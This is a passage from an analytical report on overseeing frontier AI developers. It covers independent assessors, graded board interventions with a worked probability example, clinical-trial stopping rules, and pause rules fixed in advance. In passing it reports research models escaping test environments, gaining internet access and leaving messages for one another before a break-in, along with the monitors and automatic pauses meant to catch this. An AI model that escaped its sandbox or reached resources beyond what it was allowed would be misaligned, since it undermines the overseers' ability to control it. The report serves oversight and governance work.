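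Desai mainly objects that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to do the assessments, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then be paid to approve them. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules on who can offer them, but the accord does leave these questions open.

Even an honest audit can be useless if its scope is too narrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears too narrow to have changed employers' behavior much. A developer could similarly hire an excellent auditor but limit the audit to released models, excluding the internal tests where the Hugging Face break-in began.

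### The four tests applied

| Arrangement | Who hires and dismisses | Who pays | Who sets the questions | Who sees the report first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit, as usually recommended | Board, often with the chief executive's advice | Company, on a budget the board approves | Auditors, with the board's approval | Usually the managers concerned, who comment on a draft |
| Davis-Besse review board | Operator's executives | Operator | Safety rules, and in practice the plant's papers | Operator's executives |
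| Charnock and colleagues' proposal | Outside organization | Open, but no pay tied to findings | Assessors, in at least three areas | Senior employee responsible for safety |
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | METR | Unclear | Both; limited to some monitoring systems | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's promised team | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear, but with broad access | Probably Anthropic |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce, with OpenAI's approval | Transluce; OpenAI covers computing and workspace | Both; OpenAI decides on extra access | OpenAI before the public; timing for the SSC unclear |
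| Apollo at OpenAI | Apollo | Unclear | Both, but they dispute the scope | Probably OpenAI |
| METR at OpenAI, from November 2026 | METR | Unclear | METR, within a training run OpenAI selected | Probably OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Goodfire | Unclear | Mainly OpenAI's needs | OpenAI's researchers |
| Accord: internal safety teams | Company | Company | Company | Probably executives |
| Accord: outside auditors | Company | Company | Undefined | Undefined; a board committee oversees findings |
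| Staff hired by a safety committee | Committee | Foundation or trust | Committee | Committee |

The last arrangement does best because nothing in it depends on management, but as far as outsiders can tell, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has adopted it. Its weakness is access, since three people working for the SSC would still need the business to let them see test logs, whereas METR and Apollo already have people who know where to look. A small staff that directs outside assessors would probably be better than either alone.

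### Cost, leaks and capture

Charnock and colleagues concede that embedded assessors take up the time of engineers, lawyers and security staff. But the salaries of a few assessors are a minor expense compared with the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI said had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research."

Finding qualified assessors may be harder. If all six companies in the accord wanted a permanent team as big as Apollo's, they would need 36 assessors, and few organizations can supply them. At two per company, the minimum at an American nuclear plant, they would need only 12. With so few assessors, it would make sense to start with internal testing, which boards currently learn least about.

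Developers also worry that assessors will carry secrets to a competitor. The usual precautions are company laptops, a ban on taking copies away and a waiting period before an assessor can join another developer. Charnock and colleagues point out that with strict enough rules, assessors could pose less risk than employees, who may be free to move straight to a rival.

The risk of leaks is mainly a reason not to publish too much. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR gave each participating company a private report and let the company approve which nonpublic information METR could disclose. A board committee is already bound to keep its company's secrets, so it could have received the private report too.

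Lawsuits are a better reason for caution. A court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. California is suing OpenAI, so some of OpenAI's directors might prefer not to have a written list of everything that went wrong. Their lawyers can advise on how to commission a report, but a safety committee that avoids written findings can't easily show later that it did its job.

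Capture is the most serious of the three objections. Assessors who spend months among friendly engineers may come to see problems the way the engineers do. This seems to have happened to the inspectors at Davis-Besse. Charnock et al. suggest rotating assessors and having colleagues who don't work at the company review their findings.

Access matters nearly as much as a fee to organizations like Transluce and Goodfire, and management can withdraw it. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but it hopes to return for a deeper assessment in early 2027 and needs OpenAI's permission. Goodfire reportedly turned down an offer from OpenAI to buy it for more than $5 billion, which suggests some independence, but its main readers are still OpenAI's researchers.

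Apollo complained publicly about OpenAI less than a month into its pilot, so this pressure doesn't silence everyone. It would be even weaker if the SSC decided which assessors could come back.

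## When to intervene, and by what means

A safety board that suspects concealment can ask for records, hire outside investigators, hold back a release or stop a training run without dismissing the chief executive. In 2023 OpenAI's directors went from private conversations to a dismissal, which was reversed in less than a week.

### From a request for data to a dismissal

| Step | What it costs | Whether the board can undo it | What it can achieve |
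|---|---|---|---|
| Request for data | Hours of staff time | Yes, though the chief executive may now know of the suspicion | Checks one claim against the records |
| Outside inquiry | Legal fees, executives' time and weeks or months of rumor | Partly; the board can end it, but people will remember it | Establishes who knew what, and when |
| Delayed release | Lost sales and lost ground to competitors | Yes, apart from the lost time | Prevents harm from that release while the board finds out more |
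| Halt to training | Idle computing power and a delay to later models | Yes, apart from the lost time | Prevents harm from models still in development |
| Dismissal | Upheaval, and perhaps the loss of staff, investors and partners | Rarely, and not without damage | Removes the person who hid the information |

A request for data attracts the least attention if the board routinely makes similar requests. A committee that asks for two or three test logs every quarter can include the one it is worried about without accusing anyone.

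An inquiry alone is usually too slow to prevent harm. WilmerHale's review of Altman's dismissal took about three months, so a board that starts an inquiry a week before a launch will probably also have to delay the launch.

Few overseers can take all five steps. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can hold back a release, but its power to halt training depends on a contract that OpenAI has not published. The board of OpenAI PBC decides whether to dismiss Altman. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano have no vote on that board, though Stokel-Walker reports that Christiano, like Kolter, can observe its meetings. Anthropic's trustees would have to act through the directors they elect. Kevin Frazier, who runs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen anything in Anthropic's prospectus that explicitly requires management to defer to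 the board on releases.

### Acting too soon or too late

A board that acts on a false alarm wastes money and may wrong an honest person. The next intervention will also be harder, because executives will confide in the board less and employees will take its warnings less seriously.

A board that waits too long may let the harm happen and lose the evidence. When OpenAI rebuilt a server in July 2026, it accidentally erased the messages its agents had left there. Witnesses change jobs, and an executive who senses that they are under suspicion has time to prepare an explanation.

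People notice a needless intervention, such as delaying a launch for no good reason, more than a failure to intervene. They also can't see the accidents that a delay prevents. If an accident does happen, directors can blame the executive who misled them. Part-time overseers therefore have some reason to wait longer than they should.

### An illustrative example

The figures in this example are illustrative and do not come from any study. Suppose that a board puts the chance that its chief executive is concealing a serious problem at 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19. Employees then begin to complain that the chief executive is hiding things. Each complaint is independent of the others and six times likelier if the concealment is real, so each one multiplies the odds by 6. After one complaint the odds are 6 to 19, and the probability is

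6 ÷ (6 + 19) = 24 percent

A second complaint raises the probability to 65 percent (36 ÷ 55) and a third to 92 percent (216 ÷ 235).

If the concealment is real, acting in time averts a harm of 10. A step is worth taking if

probability of concealment × harm averted > cost of the step

A delay reduces the payoff by 1, so it is worthwhile above a probability of 10 percent. A dismissal reduces it by 7, so it is worthwhile above 70 percent. The table gives the expected gain from each over doing nothing.

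| Independent complaints | Probability of concealment | Expected gain from a delay | Expected gain from a dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | −0.5 | −6.5 |
| One | 24% | 1.4 | −4.6 |
| Two | 65% | 5.5 | −0.5 |
| Three | 92% | 8.2 | 2.2 |

A delay that averts the whole harm is always better than a dismissal because it is less disruptive. A dismissal makes sense when a delay would not be enough, most obviously when the chief executive would hide the next problem too.

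A board that delays a release after one complaint should expect about three in four such delays to be false alarms. Delaying is still the right decision, but the directors will have to defend the policy. They should explain the odds to executives and investors before the first delay, because the explanation will sound like an excuse afterward.

The result also depends heavily on the starting figure. If the board had started at 1 percent instead of 5, three complaints would have raised its estimate to only 69 percent, just short of the level that justifies dismissal.

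### Three complaints from one source

If the second and third employees are only repeating what the first told them, their complaints add no evidence and the probability stays at 24 percent. A delay is still worthwhile, but a dismissal now has an expected loss of 4.6 instead of an expected gain of 2.2.

Real cases will often fall in between. If the two later employees heard the story from the first but also saw some of it themselves, each of their complaints might be 1.5 times as likely if the concealment is real as if it is not. The probability would then be about 42 percent. Asking each person how they know is therefore one of the most valuable things a director can do, and it takes very little time. In 2023, OpenAI's directors heard many of the same complaints from Murati and Sutskever without establishing how much one's account depended on the other's.

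Boards also need to count the periods when nobody complains. Suppose the chance of a complaint in any quarter is 30 percent if the chief executive is concealing something and 5 percent if not. Over three years, an honest chief executive has a 46 percent chance of drawing at least one complaint (1 − 0.95¹²). A board that has received one complaint and had eleven quarters without one should put the probability of concealment at about 1 percent, lower than its starting estimate. This holds only if employees have felt free to speak throughout.

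### When the harm will not wait

After one complaint, a director might reasonably want to wait a month and learn more. Suppose that a month's wait would reveal the whole truth, and let h be the chance that the harm, if the concealment is real, happens during that month. A delay now costs 1 for certain. Waiting costs, on average,

0.24 × [10h + 1 × (1 − h)] = 0.24 + 2.16h

because the board suffers the harm if it comes within the month and otherwise pays for a delay only if there turns out to be something to hide. Waiting is better only if h is below about 35 percent. If the model goes on sale in two weeks and would do its damage quickly, h is close to 100 percent, and the board should delay the launch at once.

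The same calculation gives a different answer for a dismissal. After one or two complaints, waiting for the truth is always better than dismissing the chief executive immediately. Even after three, waiting is better if h is below about 20 percent. A delay can reduce h to nearly zero, which gives the board time to finish an inquiry before it decides whether to dismiss the chief executive.

### How clinical trials decide when to stop

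Medical researchers have a similar problem. If a new drug is killing patients, they want to stop the trial early, but if they check the results often enough, chance alone will eventually make the drug look harmful or highly effective. Many large trials therefore have a data monitoring board, a small group of doctors and statisticians who review the results while the trial is running. The members work part-time, usually have no stake in the drug, and may meet only two or three times a year.

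These boards rely on a statistician who is independent of the team running the trial, rather than on the drug company's summary. The statistician uses the trial data to prepare a closed report comparing the patients on the drug with those on the placebo. Only the board and the statistician see it. The company attends an open session about matters such as recruitment and leaves before the closed one. The board then recommends that the trial continue, change or stop. The company formally makes the decision, but it would need a very good reason to ignore a recommendation to stop.

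The board normally agrees on its stopping rule before it sees any results. Statisticians measure the gap between the two groups by z, the difference divided by its standard error. If the drug does nothing, z will be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only 5 percent of the time. But a board that looked four times and stopped whenever z passed either value would raise a false alarm about 13 percent of the time.

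In 1979, the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed boundaries that are very strict at first and gradually relax. For four equally spaced looks, the boundary at look k is

2.024 × √(4 ÷ k)

| Look | Share of the data collected | Stop if z is beyond | Chance of this at that look if the drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | ±4.05 | 0.005% |
| 2 | 50% | ±2.86 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 75% | ±2.34 | 1.9% |
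| 4 | 100% | ±2.02 | 4.3% |

Across all four looks, the chance of a false alarm is 5 percent.

A monitoring board can also notice when a company's public account is too flattering. On March 22, 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine was 79 percent effective in an American trial. By the next day, the trial's monitoring board had told the company and the government that the figure might rest on outdated information. AstraZeneca said the figure came from a planned interim analysis, and within days it published an updated figure of 76 percent. The difference was small, and nobody established that the company had meant to mislead. But the board's part-time experts raised the problem this quickly because they had newer data that had not come through the company's press office.

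### Where the comparison fails

A trial compares two groups of patients assigned at random and counts something definite, such as deaths. A safety board oversees one company and has no control group, so it cannot calculate how often it will raise a false alarm. The factor of six in the example above would in practice be a guess.

Executives also differ from patients in that they can change their behavior to stay inside a stopping boundary. An executive who knows that two complaints will trigger an inquiry has a reason to find out who made the first.

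O'Brien and Fleming's boundaries would be dangerous for a safety board to copy. They require overwhelming evidence at the first look because early results are unreliable and a drug that works will still work in six months. But a dangerous AI model might do its worst damage before the first look. Clinical trials often require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. In the 1980s, for example, doctors were prescribing two heart drugs in the belief that they saved lives. Researchers in a large American trial stopped giving patients the drugs in 1989, after 56 of the 730 patients taking them had died, compared with 22 of 725 on the placebo.

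The parts worth copying are the independent statistician, the closed report and agreeing in advance on what will count as enough evidence. A safety committee's own staff or an embedded assessor could fill the statistician's role.

### Rules an AI developer could fix in advance

A safety committee could adopt rules such as these while nobody is under suspicion:

- If a launch request lacks any of the required test results, the committee does not consider it.
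- If an AI agent gets out of its test environment, the test stops and the committee hears within a day. Someone whose own schedule doesn't depend on the test approves the restart.
- After one complaint about an executive's honesty, the committee asks for the relevant records as part of its routine requests.
- After two complaints from people with separate knowledge, the independent directors hire investigators, and any launch that relies on that executive's word waits.

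A fixed rule makes a pause less of an accusation. It also makes it harder for an executive to talk directors out of the pause one at a time, as Sutskever feared Altman would do in 2023. But people can obey a rule's wording and defeat its purpose, for example by recording an escape as a software fault, so the committee would still need someone to read the logs.

Sharma recommends settling who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it, what must change before work restarts and who can override it. Anyone who overrides a pause would have to record the reasons before the release, so that a chief executive could not act first and explain later. Sharma also wants the chief financial officer to model a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch, including its effect on computing bills, promises to customers and executives' pay. This seems particularly useful, because a board that doesn't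 know what a delay would cost will find it hard to answer an executive who claims the company can't afford one.

OpenAI has since automated a rule much like the second one in the list. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that if a research model reaches the internet, a monitoring system alerts security staff and pauses the work. Another system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of being told to. If that system becomes unavailable, the most capable research models' output also stops, so a missing signal is treated as an alarm. A committee applies the same principle to executives when it refuses to consider a launch request that lacks a test result.

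In June 2026, on-call staff saw an alert and advised that the test did not need to stop. In September, OpenAI's monitors caught another research model gaining limited internet access, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. The automatic alert goes to security staff, and it would be simple to copy it to the SSC.

### Astra and the missing safeguards

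OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already fixed rules in advance for deciding when a model is safe to develop further and release. The framework defines levels of dangerous capability, the highest of which is "Critical." As last revised in April 2025, it contained no safeguards for models at that level because OpenAI intended to add them before any model reached it, according to Not For Private Gain.

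On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in its model Astra and paused some of the work on it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). On August 18, the company was still working out how to revise the framework, and its largest planned run of reinforcement learning was on hold (Maundrill, 2026, *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*). It restarted its largest training run on August 28.

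On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level, meaning that with the right tools it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's safety report for the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), is dated two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning.

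Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI was improvising its safeguards when it needed them. OpenAI deserves some credit, since the threshold did lead it to pause work. It would also have been hard to design good safeguards in 2025 for an ability that no model yet had. But OpenAI could have decided then who would approve the safeguards, what evidence the approvers would need and how long outsiders would have to test them. Instead, it settled the safeguards while preparing to release the model.

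The new monitoring among those safeguards also needed about 20 percent extra computing, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A company has more reason to argue about that much extra computing when a launch is weeks away than when it is a year away.

The framework's account of the overseers was also out of date. It predated the restructuring, so employees who consulted it in August would not have found any mention of the SSC's power to require safeguards or stop a release, which the attorneys general had negotiated. The committee's role in the decisions about Astra isn't publicly known.

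### Who has actually delayed anything

The clearest evidence that part-time overseers have delayed a frontier model is Kolter's testimony in the Musk trial that the SSC formally requested a delay twice. Nobody has published which models were involved, how long the delays lasted or what prompted them. The account comes from the committee's own chair, but he gave it under oath, and OpenAI's records could be used to disprove it if it were wrong.

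The transcript is dated May 12, 2026, the same day an agent left the first note on the message board that preceded the Hugging Face break-in. Kolter described delays to models awaiting the committee's final review, but the agents on the message board were not awaiting any review.

Anthropic's delay of November 2026 appears to have been the executives' decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Dario Amodei wrote that "we recently decided" to require a higher standard of alignment and security. Anthropic therefore put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Neither the passage nor Lotz's two reports, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails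 in new essay* (2026), mention the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). Directors or trustees may have been consulted or may have pressed for the delay in private, but no public evidence shows that they ordered it.

The delay therefore shows that Anthropic's executives are willing to slow down, at a cost that Amodei called "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but not that the trust could make them do so if they were unwilling. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible. They disagree about how much to slow down, and would still disagree whoever made the decision.

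A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked how anyone could know that the delay was real, since Anthropic might have planned to spend those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that an employee would expose a fake delay. Anthropic's directors could settle the question without a whistleblower by comparing the training schedules from before and after the decision.

Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Amodei also wants a law to stop developers from training or deploying models above certain capability levels unless their safety and security have improved to match. Neither executives nor directors could waive such a law, but it would still depend on someone honestly reporting that a model had reached the threshold.

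### Models that only the company uses

A committee that acts only before a release will miss risks from models the company is still training, testing or using itself. Such a model can write code, handle passwords and reach the internet for months before anyone asks to release it. Some models, like the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack, are never put forward for release.

The OpenAI rules that are easiest to enforce are weaker for models used inside the company. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers internal use. In May 2026 the company also published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's SB 53 and European rules. OpenAI can be penalized under SB 53 for breaking its commitments in the Frontier Governance Framework, but Not For Private Gain found that this framework mostly covers models released to outsiders.

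Overseers who read the reports released with a model can learn only what has already happened inside the company. The Astra system card is more than 70 pages long, and its section on internal deployment takes up less than one, though a later section also uses data from employees' work with the company's coding tool.

A committee could instead require approval before a model gains new opportunities to do harm: before a very large training run, before employees start using it with access to company systems, and before tests resume after a serious incident. OpenAI has moved some way toward this. In November it described safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to employee use, and again before public release. EconoTimes does not report a role for the SSC in these reviews.

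Requiring three approvals per model would mean roughly ten decisions a year at OpenAI's recent average of about 3.4 launches a year. If the SSC's four members gave the committee a combined 288 hours a year, they could spend about 28 hours on each decision, or seven per member, if they did nothing else with that time. The committee would need staff to handle the routine cases and bring it the difficult ones.

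Anthropic has adopted a different safeguard as an experiment. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on making its successors more capable. The delay would give overseers a chance to object, but only if someone told them when it had begun. If a board met once a quarter, the chance that a scheduled meeting would fall within the 14 days would be about 15 percent (14 ÷ 91).

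### What to have ready before a dismissal

The legal test for dismissing a chief executive is not very demanding, but making the decision last is harder. David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert who testified for Musk, said a board may properly dismiss a chief executive who it determines is not advancing the mission, according to Piedmont Exedra.

Preparation reduces the loss from a dismissal and so makes it easier to justify. If it cut the loss in the worked example from 7 to 5, a dismissal would be worthwhile at any probability above 50 percent, rather than 70, and two independent complaints would be enough to justify it.

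Before dismissing an executive, the board needs a successor who has agreed to serve, knows the reasons for the dismissal and will defend it in public. In 2023, Murati did not meet the last condition, because her support for the dismissal lasted only days. Companies that had a succession plan suffered less after a forced dismissal, although the plan may not have been the cause.

The board also needs evidence that it can show people. If it says only that the chief executive was "not consistently candid", employees have to trust directors they have probably never met. A page of dated facts would be much more persuasive. For example, it could state that the chief executive told the committee on Monday that the model had passed every test, but the log shows that he had opened the report of a failure the previous Thursday. Because these facts come from records, the board need not expose the employee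 who first raised the alarm. If the board can't write that page, it may not yet know whether the chief executive hid the failure or never heard of it, and it should probably delay the release and keep investigating.

The independent directors should have their own lawyers, because the company's general counsel usually reports to the chief executive. The lawyers can check how to call a valid meeting when the chief executive is also a director, what the employment contract allows, how to preserve messages, and what the board can publish without defaming anyone. At a listed company such as Anthropic, they would also have to prepare the public filing due within four business days of a chief executive's dismissal.

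Finally, the board needs a plan for employees and partners. Employees will want to know who is in charge, whether their projects will continue and what will happen to their shares, and a director should be ready to answer them in person on the first day. The board should find out in advance which suppliers and investors could hire the staff or cut off computing power, and what their contracts allow. It can do much of this preparation in ordinary times by reviewing successors every year, keeping a law firm available and asking what would happen if the chief executive were suddenly unable to work. Directors must wait until the announcement to call the most important partners, because news of an earlier call could reach the chief executive first, but they can decide beforehand who will make each call and what to say.
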